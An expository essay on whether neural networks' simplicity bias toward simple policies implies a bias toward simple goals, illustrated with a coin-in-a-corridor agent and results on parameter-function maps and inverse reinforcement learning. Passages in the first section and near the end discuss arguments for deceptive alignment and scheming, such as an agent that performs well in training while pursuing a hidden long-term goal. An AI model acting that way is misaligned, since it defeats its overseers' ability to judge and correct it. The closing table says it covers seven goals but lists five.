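# Simple policies and simple goals under a neural network's simplicity bias

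## Policies, goals and the inference from one kind of simplicity to the other

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to compute functions with short descriptions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as a tendency of learning algorithms, such as stochastic gradient descent, to find solutions that encode "simple functions". Stochastic gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. Given dots that lie roughly on a line, a network with this bias will tend to fit something close to a straight line, although its weights could equally well encode a wild curve through the same dots.

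Some writers on AI safety extend this reasoning to goals. A neural network can control an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and people naturally describe agents by their goals. So if training favours simple functions, perhaps it also favours agents with simple goals. If so, we could expect the simplest goal and have far fewer possibilities to consider. Good performance in training doesn't determine an agent's goal, and according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), agents that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated the behaviour.

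A policy is a function from observations to actions, which is different from a goal. Whether a short description of the policy implies a short description of the goal depends on how the two are related.

### A corridor and its vocabulary

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A coin lies in either cell 1 or cell 5. The agent starts at random in cell 2, 3 or 4 and moves one cell left or right at each step. It sees only which cell it is in and which side the coin is on. Each run, or episode, ends when the agent reaches cell 1 or cell 5.

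*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives exact definitions for most of what one wants to say about such an agent. The paper is about how a machine might infer human preferences from human behaviour, but its definitions are not specific to humans.

The corridor is a *Markov decision process*, a world in which the next state depends only on the present state and the present action. Armstrong and Mindermann leave rewards out at first and write such a world as ⟨S, A, T, ŝ⟩: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a starting state ŝ. In the corridor a state is a cell together with a coin side, the actions are left and right, and T moves the agent one cell in the chosen direction with probability 1. (The random start departs slightly from their definition,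 but nothing turns on it.)

A *policy*, π, is a function from what the agent observes to what it does. It covers every possible input, including those that never came up in training. "Always move right" is a policy. Three cells and two coin sides make six inputs, and with two moves available on each, there are 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies.

A goal is represented by a *reward function*, R, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of a state and an action. (Some authors use a utility function, U, instead.) Let R_coin assign 1 to the move that lands on the coin and 0 to any other move, and let R_right assign 1 to the move into cell 5 and 0 to any other. These functions differ on only two of the corridor's twelve pairs of an input and a move. Both occur when the coin is on the left, and they are the step from cell 2 into cell 1 and the step from cell 4 into cell 5. When the coin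 is on the right, the two functions are identical.

Armstrong and Mindermann define a *planner*, p, as a function that turns a goal, given as a reward function, into a policy, with all the agent's errors and biases included. One of their examples is the greedy planner, which picks the move with the highest immediate reward. If it breaks ties by going right, then given R_coin and a coin on the left, it goes left from cell 2, where the coin is one step away, and right from cells 3 and 4, where neither move gives any immediate reward. A planner with more foresight and the same goal would go left from all three cells. When p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of the policy π.

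The most general measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of around a million. K(x) depends on the programming language, but switching between any two languages changes it by at most the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. This length is a constant, the same for every x. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, one could design a language that writes a chosen object as "0" and needs enormous programs for everything else. Discussions of complexity often ignore the constant anyway, and Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, says it is unclear to him when this is justified.

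The choice of language matters in the corridor. Six bits are enough to list a policy's moves, so every policy can be described in at most six bits plus a fixed decoder, and a change of language can reorder all 64 policies by simplicity. Either "move right" or "move towards the coin" can be a single instruction, depending on whether the language has a word for right or for the coin's side. Calling one simpler than the other therefore requires specifying a language or some other measure, such as the number of weights that a network uses for each.

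A *prior* is a probability distribution over possibilities before any evidence comes in. A uniform prior over policies gives each of the 64 a probability of 1/64. A simplicity prior gives more probability to policies with a lower K.

### Eight policies that pass training

During training, the coin is always in cell 5. Only three of the six inputs occur, and the agent reaches the coin from every start if and only if it moves right on all three. A policy that does this is *training-consistent*. Training doesn't constrain the moves on the other three inputs, where the coin is in cell 1, so 2³ = 8 policies are training-consistent, and all of them earn a perfect score in training. The table shows the moves each policy makes in cells 2, 3 and 4 (L for left, R for right) when the coin is in cell 1, and the results.

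| Moves in cells 2, 3, 4 | What happens when the coin is on the left |
|---|---|
| R R R | Walks to cell 5 from every start and never gets the coin |
| R R L | Ends up shuttling between cells 3 and 4 for ever, from every start |
| R L R | Shuttles between cells 2 and 3 if it starts in either; walks to cell 5 from cell 4 |
| R L L | Ends up shuttling between cells 2 and 3 for ever, from every start |
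| L R R | Gets the coin from cell 2; walks to cell 5 from cells 3 and 4 |
| L R L | Gets the coin from cell 2; shuttles between cells 3 and 4 if it starts in either |
| L L R | Gets the coin from cells 2 and 3; walks to cell 5 from cell 4 |
| L L L | Gets the coin from every start |

The first row is the policy one would describe as "go right", and the last row is "go to the coin". The greedy planner produces L R R when given R_coin, so an observer who saw this agent walk away from a coin two cells away might mistake its lack of foresight for a different goal. Four of the eight policies get stuck from at least one start, and it is hard to say what goal, if any, they have.

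*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states that, in general, an agent with the wrong goal can do nearly as well as possible in training if situations where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behavior are rare. In the corridor, such situations never occur in training.

The corridor is a simplified version of an experiment in CoinRun, a platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues (2022) replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Raw scores are misleading because an agent that runs past coins still bumps into many of them. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got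 the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

### From simple functions to simple goals

The reasoning that leads from simplicity bias to a prediction about goals has four steps.

1. Training favours simple functions: among the functions that fit the training data, a network tends to end up with one of low complexity.
2. A trained agent's policy is such a function.
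3. A simple policy comes from a simple goal.
4. So training favours agents with simple goals.

Step 1 is an empirical claim about networks. Step 2 is nearly true by definition, since the network that controls an agent computes a map from observations to actions. Together they support only the claim that training favours simple policies. The argument's claims about goals all depend on step 3.

People do reason this way, usually without stating step 3. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that a capable model will not adopt its developers' intended goal merely because it understands what they intended. They write that gradient descent does the selecting, and that it favors low training loss and inductive biases that "favor, for example, simple goals". The study they cite for this, by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, is about the functions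 that networks compute and does not deal with goals. Elsewhere in the paper they are more guarded, saying that broad goals might emerge from simplicity bias if a network can represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions in English". That condition concerns how a network stores a goal internally, which is a separate question.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) apply the inference to deception, which they define as behaving well in training to serve some other, long-term goal. They argue that when the outcome of training depends little on the path it takes, a general simplicity bias favours deception, because a simpler long-term goal can replace the goal of predicting well while performance stays good. They count only the complexity that a goal adds to a good model of the world, since they reason that honest and deceptive systems both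 need such a model. They also think the goal of prediction is simple enough to compete with these long-term goals, unlike the goal of satisfying human preferences.

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. It compares two goals that would both have worked in CoinRun's training levels, "pick up the coin and go to the end" and "go to the end", and suggests that the second takes fewer weights to encode. Encoding the goal in fewer weights leaves more weights free to vary. In a space of three weights, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to run into the surface. The post therefore conjectures that an agent will by default pick up the simplest goal that succeeds in training, and it suggests some experiments that might check this.

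The post's argument is about goals, but the weights it counts are those that encode a policy, as a footnote acknowledges. Two claims are supposed to connect goals to policies: simple goals generally allow simple policies, and "complex goals only have complex policies". The two claims are very different, and only the second implies step 3.

A simple planner with a simple goal always yields a simple policy. A program for the planner p, a program for the reward function R, and a few lines that run the planner on the reward function together form a program for the policy π. Therefore K(π) ≤ K(p) + K(R) + c, where c is a small constant that covers those few lines. But the inequality sets no lower limit on K(π). A ship's captain may have intricate reasons for preferring one harbour to every other and still need only the instruction "steer west". If complex goals can also produce simple policies,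 then a preference for simple policies need not amount to a preference for simple goals.

The two preferences are also formally separate. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using one prior over reward functions and another over policies, and either can change without the other. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that a "simplicity prior" over an AI system's motivations usually refers to the simplicity of the goal in isolation, not of the whole configuration of weights that produces the goal-directed behaviour. But the evidence about networks bears most directly on the function those weights compute.

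Not every argument from simplicity needs step 3. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, discuss the hope that human feedback is close enough to human values that the simplest behaviour fitting the feedback is the intended one. As support, they cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers corrects some of the weaker model's mistakes. They grant that other errors, such as sycophancy, survive because a simple bad habit can fit flawed feedback very well. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) develops the more pessimistic argument that a heuristic that complies with the specification on most training inputs can take fewer effective parameters than real adoption of the intended objective. These works differ over how far to trust the simplicity bias, but both compare whole ways of behaving, so the comparison would still hold if step 3 were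 false.

The predictions differ most clearly in an example from Carlsmith. Suppose that "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for a system with a detailed model of the world. If training selected strongly for simple goals, and the path of training made no difference, we should expect an agent that wants hydrogen even though only gold coins mattered in training. It would collect coins in order to get hydrogen later. Carlsmith doubts that training works like this. He also notes that, in this argument, every difference in simplicity comes from the content of the goal. An agent that wants hydrogen has to work out repeatedly that collecting coins is the way to get it, and that reasoning may require additional weights. A bias toward simple functions could therefore disfavour the hydrogen agent, however simple its goal.

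## What a neural network's simplicity bias ranks

Much of the evidence that training favours simple functions comes from untrained networks. Researchers draw a network's weights at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many millions of times. If simple functions turn up far more often than complex ones, the network has a simplicity bias before it sees any data. Separate experiments test whether the bias survives training.

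### The probability of a function

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis laid out this approach in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), the study that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann cite. The paper centers on the *parameter-function map*, which takes each setting θ of a network's weights to the function f_θ that the network computes with them. The map is many-to-one. When a network gives only yes-or-no answers, a small change in one weight usually changes none of them, so an enormous number of settings compute the same function. Some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

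Suppose we draw the weights from a distribution P_par, typically a bell curve around zero. The probability of getting the function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] P_par(θ) dθ,

where the bracket equals 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise. So P(f) is the share of weight space that f occupies, with likelier regions counting for more. It is a prior over functions. A network that controlled the agent in the corridor would give each of the 64 policies a probability of this kind, and there is no reason to expect 1/64 for each.

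Valle Pérez and colleagues take an upper limit on such probabilities from earlier work by Dingle, Camargo and Louis, who derived it for a broad class of maps from inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which no program can compute in general. The constants a and b depend on the network and the choice of stand-in, but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. Changing b raises or lowers the limit for every function.

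The bound follows from a coding argument. Anyone who knows the architecture and P_par can, in principle, work out the probability of every function and give more probable functions shorter code words. A function with probability 1/1024, for example, gets a code word of about ten bits. A full description of f therefore needs about −log₂ P(f) bits, plus the bits that describe the architecture and the weight distribution. Rearranging this gives the bound with a = 1 and b equal to the number of those extra bits. For a neural network, b is small because the program only has to read in a list of weights and evaluate the network on each input. When K̃ replaces K, a and b also have to account for the difference between K̃ and K.

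A complex function can't have a high probability under the bound, but a simple function can have a low one. A map that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy the bound, so experiments are needed to show whether networks are biased.

### Experiments with 128 inputs

In the main experiments, the function takes seven bits and returns one bit. It has 2⁷ = 128 inputs, so listing the outputs in numerical order of the inputs gives a string of 128 zeros and ones that specifies the function completely. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

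Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly compute K̃ with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a relative of the method behind zip files. The algorithm reads through the string and cuts it into "words", starting a new one whenever the current stretch stops matching anything earlier. K̃ is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times the logarithm of the string's length (7 here). A string of all zeros or all ones gets the minimum score of 7. The string 010101… scores low because it repeats, while a random string scores high.

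The measure has a blind spot. The binary digits of π come from a short program but don't repeat, so Lempel-Ziv rates them as complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore assume that the map doesn't mainly produce pseudorandom outputs of this kind, and they call this perhaps the least understood of their conditions. (The policy of an agent that plans might fall into the same gap, with a short program behind a complicated table.)

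Their network had two hidden layers of 40 units each. They drew its weights up to 10¹⁰ times and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. Instead, the frequencies varied over as many orders of magnitude as the sample could reveal, and every frequent function had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference. The frequencies followed Zipf's law. The r-th most common function had a probability of 1/(128 ln 2 × r), which is about 1.1% for the most common one. They estimated from this fit that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation, since 10¹⁰ draws can show only about ten.

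The result also holds for measures of complexity other than Lempel-Ziv. Probability fell as the shortest Boolean expression for the function got longer, and as the function scored higher on two measures of how easily a change in the input changes the output. In a larger network that sorts photographs, there was a similar relation between probability and the share of images close to a boundary between different answers.

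All these networks had nearly the same bias, so the experiments couldn't show that the bias, and not some other property, makes networks generalise well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, January 2025). They used networks with ten layers of width 40 on the same 128 inputs, with the tanh function as each unit's response. In such a network, the spread of the initial weights, σ_w, controls the bias, which is strong at σ_w = 1 and much weaker at σ_w = 8.

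They trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs until all 64 answers were right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. The networks with the strong bias made far fewer test errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did poorly when it was very complex. A learner that picked uniformly among the functions that fit did no better than chance, whatever the target. Image recognition showed the same pattern: networks with more widely spread initial weights made more errors on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10).

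The difference arises because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the weakly biased network, at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that a random network almost always computes one of them. At σ_w = 1, P(f) falls at about the rate 2^(−K), which cancels the growth in the number of functions, so every level of complexity gets about the same total probability.

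Even the strongly biased network spreads its prior about evenly over levels of complexity, rather than concentrating it on the simplest functions. The training examples then rule out functions that don't fit them. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs gets 64 independently drawn examples right about 4% of the time, and 128 examples about 0.1% of the time. As the training set grows, the remaining functions cluster around the complexity of the target. In the experiments with σ_w = 1, the single most common result was typically simpler than the target, but different random starts led to many different functions. It is therefore defensible to say that training favours simple functions in networks like these, but the experiments don't show that it finds the simplest function that fits.

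### From random weights to trained networks

There is an idealised form of training in which P(f) settles everything. Draw random weights, throw them away if the network gets any training example wrong, and repeat until one gets them all right. The probability of ending up with f is then the Bayesian posterior,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits the training set S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Among those functions, the odds stay exactly as they were. If random weights computed "always move right" four times as often as "move towards the coin", training in the corridor would leave the ratio at four to one, since both policies pass.

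Nobody trains large networks this way, because it would take far too long. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows a path from a single random setting, and it could well reach some functions more often than their share of weight space suggests. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this by training the same network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They treated each pattern of answers on the test images as one function, which gives about 10³⁰ functions that fit the training data. They estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width.

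The two distributions agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both, and each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. SGD's average error was 1.88%, against 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The agreement also held for other architectures, datasets and variants of SGD, though more loosely in some cases.

This evidence has limits. The test sets never exceeded 100 items, the tasks had only two classes, and the posterior is itself an approximation. When the experimenters randomised 20% of the training labels, SGD and the posterior no longer matched closely. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. The experimenters suggest that wrong labels weaken the bias, so that other influences on SGD start to matter. The test images also came from the same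 collection as the training images, so the close agreement is weaker evidence about the corridor, where "move right" and "move towards the coin" disagree on a kind of input that never occurs in training.

More recent results conflict about how much SGD improves generalisation. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples and found that it generalised worse than one trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used more data and found that typical networks that fit the data often generalise as well as SGD-trained ones or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, because a sampling technique from statistical physics can estimate how many weight settings of such networks reach each level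 of training and test accuracy. These are their results for the smallest of their three networks on the ten classes of handwritten digits.

| Training images | Test accuracy of typical random weights that fit | Test accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

With 30 images, gradient descent finds functions quite unlike a typical draw from the posterior. The gap narrows as the data grow, though not always. For a deeper network on the same digits, it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Mingard and colleagues saw the general trend in the odd-or-even experiment, where SGD matched the posterior more closely as they went from 1,000 training images to 20,000. P(f) therefore seems a decent first guess at what training produces when data are plentiful,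 and a poor one when they are scarce. However, networks with binary weights are very different from the ones people deploy, and Pakman and colleagues say they don't aim to model modern large-scale training.

### How far the bias extends

The strength of the bias depends on the network's design, as the comparison of σ_w = 1 with σ_w = 8 suggests. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the activation function, the rule by which each unit responds to its input, can change the bias's strength. The paper also argues that the bias isn't always desirable, and attributes to it shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports on networks with specialised activation functions that favour complex functions instead. It also describes work on transformers, the architecture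 of today's large language models, whose simplicity bias is so extreme that they fail to learn some noisy datasets constructed for the purpose. The claim that neural networks are biased toward simplicity is therefore about common architectures with common initial weights. Even for those, Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the optimiser introduces. The experiments also mostly concern supervised tasks, where each training input comes with its correct answer, and not agents that learn from reward.

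*Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that it is neither useful nor clearly meaningful to say that a network's prior approximates the universal simplicity prior, an idealised distribution in which probability falls exponentially with Kolmogorov complexity. Any method of prediction corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so any method can count as having some simplicity bias. The experiments are still informative, because Lempel-Ziv complexity is defined without reference to neural networks and the correlation could have failed to appear. But the paper's objection is a reason not to assume that what is simple in one sense is simple in another. In the corridor, the ranking of "move right" and "move towards the coin" depended on the choice of language. For a network, the architecture and the encoding of the inputs play the role of the language, so a goal that is simple to state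 in English need not be simple for the network.

### Simple functions and simple mechanisms

P(f) is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute f. Two networks that give the same output on every input therefore count as one function, however differently they work inside. K̃(f) doesn't distinguish them either, because it depends only on the string of outputs. For an agent, f is the policy, so the bias ranks whole tables of observations and actions.

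Suppose two agents both walk to the coin from every cell of the corridor. The first has a reflex to step toward whichever side the coin is on. The second has a map of the corridor, a representation of the coin as the thing to reach, and a routine that tries both moves on the map before picking one. Someone who asks what goals these agents have would surely want to tell them apart, but their tables are identical, so an experiment that counts functions would count them as the same one.

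To separate them we need a measure of the *mechanism*, such as the number of parameters it uses. Suppose, for illustration, that the reflex works whenever each of 20 weights lies in a particular quarter of its range, and that the planning agent needs 30 such weights, with all other weights free to take any value. Random weights then produce the reflex with probability 4⁻²⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰ and the planner with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. Among random networks with this table, reflexes would outnumber planners by about a million to one. If planning instead took 20 weights and the reflex took 30, the odds would reverse, but K̃(f) would stay the same and so would P(f), which is the sum of the two probabilities. A very strong bias toward mechanisms that use few parameters can therefore be impossible to detect from either quantity.

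A mechanism that uses few parameters always computes a simple function, because a list of those parameters, together with the architecture, is a short description of the function. But an arbitrarily complex mechanism can also compute a simple function. For example, a network could carry out an elaborate calculation, multiply the result by zero and output "right" for every input.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the ordinary practice of keeping a network's weights small is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. The norm measures the overall size of the weights, and it can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, in a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes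 the norm but not the network's outputs. The *minimum* norm, however, is taken over all the networks that compute a given function, so it is a property of the function. It would describe the mechanism of a trained network only if training had reached the minimum.

Arguments about what is inside an agent therefore need evidence about mechanisms, which the experiments on P(f) don't provide. This includes Carlsmith's arguments, which depend on how many parameters a goal takes up.

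## Goals that share a policy and policies that share a goal

The experiments on simplicity bias rank policies, so drawing conclusions about goals requires knowing which goals go with which policies. Much of what is known about this comes from research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would explain a given policy, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Usually, far too many reward functions explain the policy to single one out.

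### Rewards that leave the policy unchanged

Most of this work assumes an optimal planner. An agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy earns the highest expected return from every state. With γ = 0.9, an agent with the goal R_right that starts in cell 2 of the corridor gets its reward of 1 on the third move, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. "Always move right" is its only optimal policy, whichever side the coin is on.

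Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If rewards depend only on the state, the policy π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under the action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the return that the policy earns from each state. The condition means that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to a better state. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero, so every policy satisfies the condition and is optimal. Multiplying R by a positive number doesn't change which policies satisfy it.

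Ng and Russell suggested heuristics for choosing among the remaining rewards, such as preferring a reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by a wide margin. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also used a penalty that leaves only a few states with any reward. This penalty favors simple goals, but the researchers added it themselves, and nothing in the policy implies it.

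Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless if the agent goes on collecting the constant forever, but it can change the optimal policy when episodes end, as they do in the corridor. Suppose the agent gets −1 for each move left and 0 for each move right, so that "always move right" is the only optimal policy. Adding 1 to both rewards gives the policy-matching reward for "always move right", which is 1 for each move right and 0 for each move left. With this reward, an optimal agent in cell 4 will shuttle between cells 3 and 4 forever, for a return of about 4.74, rather than step into cell 5, collect 1 and finish.

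A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which adds rewards to guide an agent during learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that it never changes which policies are optimal. Choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state s, with 0 for any state that ends the episode. Then replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

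where s′ is the next state. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. On the next step it pays back what it has just received, so only the two ends of a path count. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the return after T steps as

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where G is the return without shaping. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero if the episode has ended, and it shrinks to nothing if the path goes on for ever. The term Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control.

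To check this in the corridor, let Φ be 0.5 in cell 3 and 0 everywhere else. Each move into cell 3 then adds 0.45 to the reward, and each move out of it subtracts 0.5. These are the returns for an agent that starts in cell 3.

| Path from cell 3 | Return under R_right | Return after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Right twice, into cell 5 | 0.9 | −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Left twice, into cell 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
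| Back and forth between cells 3 and 2 for ever | 0 | (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) = −0.5 |

Shaping lowers the return of every path by exactly 0.5, so the best path is still the best, even though the shaped reward looks like a different goal that rewards entering cell 3 and penalizes leaving it. This result requires Φ to be 0 at the end of an episode. If Φ were 2 in cell 1, the step from cell 2 into cell 1 would earn 1.8, and the agent would take it rather than walk right for 0.81.

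Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than positive scaling and potential shaping can make the agent's new policy a bad one for the original reward. In a known environment, many more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe all of them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their result implies that a reward function makes "always move right" the only optimal policy exactly when there is a number Ψ(s) for each of the corridor's six inputs, with Ψ = 0 at the end of an episode, that meets two conditions. The reward for moving right from s to s′ must equal Ψ(s) − γΨ(s′), and the reward for moving left must be less than the same expression with s′ as the state that move leads to. So the policy restricts the twelve numbers in a reward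 function only by six inequalities.

An agent that makes random errors reveals more about its goal. Skalse and colleagues consider a planner that chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the best return available after that move and β measures the agent's reliability. With the goal R_right and β = 10, an agent in cell 4 has a Q of 1 for right and 0.81 for left, so it goes right about 87% of the time. If we halve the reward, it goes right only about 72% of the time, so scaling now changes the policy, though potential shaping still doesn't. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that potential shaping leaves rewards for pairs of states and actions ambiguous no matter how rich the data. For a closely related kind of noisy agent, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the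 logarithm of the policy's probabilities is always one of the rewards that explain it.

### One goal and several policies

Agents with the same goal can also have different policies. These four agents all have the goal R_coin and differ only in foresight or in their beliefs about the corridor.

| Agent | Moves in cells 2, 3, 4 with the coin in cell 5 | Moves in cells 2, 3, 4 with the coin in cell 1 |
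|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, with true beliefs | R R R | L L L |
| Greedy, breaks ties by going right | R R R | L R R |
| Plans ahead, believes the coin is always in cell 5 | R R R | R R R |
| Plans ahead, believes "left" moves it right and "right" moves it left | L L L | R R R |

The planner with true beliefs, the greedy agent and the agent that believes the coin never moves all pass training. The last of these always goes right, which is probably the simplest of the three policies on most measures, since it ignores the input. A bias toward simple policies could therefore favour an agent with a cruder belief without favouring a simpler goal.

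Foresight can also make an agent worse at a task. A greedy planner with the policy-matching reward for "always move right" reaches cell 5 every time, while an optimal planner with the same reward shuttles between cells 3 and 4 and fails in training.

Poor performance in a new situation can therefore indicate a different goal or a lack of skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports a check for this in two cheese-finding tasks. The trained policies did well on levels where the true goal and a proxy goal called for the same behaviour. On levels where the goals called for different behaviour, the experimenters scored the policies on the proxy goal, which training had never rewarded. The policies were still skilled enough to pursue it, so a lack of skill wasn't the main reason for their low scores on the true goal.

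Agents with different goals can also follow the same policy if their beliefs differ in a way that offsets the difference in goals. An agent that wants to reach cell 1, but believes that "right" moves it left, will always move right. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) proves more generally that, for noisy agents, a continuous range of rewards, and even different transition rules, can produce the same optimal policy.

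### Three degrees of agreement

Two goals can agree in every environment, in one environment, or only on the inputs that occur in training. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish agreement in one environment from agreement in all of them. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies for every action set, transition function and discount factor. When rewards depend only on the state and the environment never terminates, this happens exactly when one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states are equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh regard such differences as superficial. Potential shaping also makes only a superficial difference if rewards can depend on transitions and the discount factor γ is fixed.

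Goals that lead to the same behavior in only one environment are different goals. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid of squares that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y, though less than x, and pass through y when that adds no steps. With the original walls, its behavior doesn't show which goal it has. In a new layout, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent that also values y goes to y.

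An experimenter who can set the laws of transition at will can measure such differences to any precision. Amin and Singh's procedure first gives the agent direct choices between pairs of states, to find its best and worst. For every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. By contrast, a single environment can leave a lot undecided. In 10-by-10 grids with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, the best single-environment method they tried was still off by more than 5 on its worst square. (Armstrong and Mindermann add a further source of ambiguity, an unknown planner, which observing more environments need not remove.)

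Step 3 of the argument from simple functions to simple goals holds that a simple policy comes from a simple goal. This fails if a simple goal and a complex one produce the same simple policy in even one environment. Suppose the agent gets 1 for entering cell 5 and c for entering cell 1, where c is a number between 0 and 0.5 with a million random binary digits. Since c is below 0.81, the agent always moves right. One line of code describes its policy, but its reward function takes about a million bits to describe. Those digits are part of its goal, because if we offered it a choice between entering cell 1 for certain and a gamble that leads to cell 5 with probability q and otherwise to nothing, it would prefer the gamble only when q was greater than c. So an optimal planner with a complex goal can have a simple policy. It may be that no real network would ever acquire such a goal, but the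 reason would have to come from how networks store goals, since the simplicity of the policy doesn't rule it out.

Some goals agree only on the training inputs, as R_right and R_coin do. Carlsmith's hydrogen-seeking agent is another example, although it collects coins only as a means. Since no move in the corridor changes the coin's side, training does not constrain six of the twelve numbers in the reward function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises this to noisy agents, whose behaviour determines a reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that never arise. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if a system learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another with very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

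The table below compares seven goals to R_right, assuming an optimal planner with γ = 0.9. All seven make "always move right" optimal on the training inputs.

| Goal | Optimal behaviour in the corridor | Where it agrees with R_right |
|---|---|---|
| Half of R_right | Always right | Every environment |
| R_right with the potential of 0.5 in cell 3 | Always right | Every environment with the same γ, provided that no episode ends in cell 3 |
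| 0.6 for entering cell 5, plus 0.3 for landing on the coin | Always right | The corridor, but not a corridor with a wall between cells 4 and 5 |
| −1 for each move left, 0 for each move right | Always right | The corridor, but not one where the two moves swap effects |
| R_coin | Towards the coin | The training inputs only |
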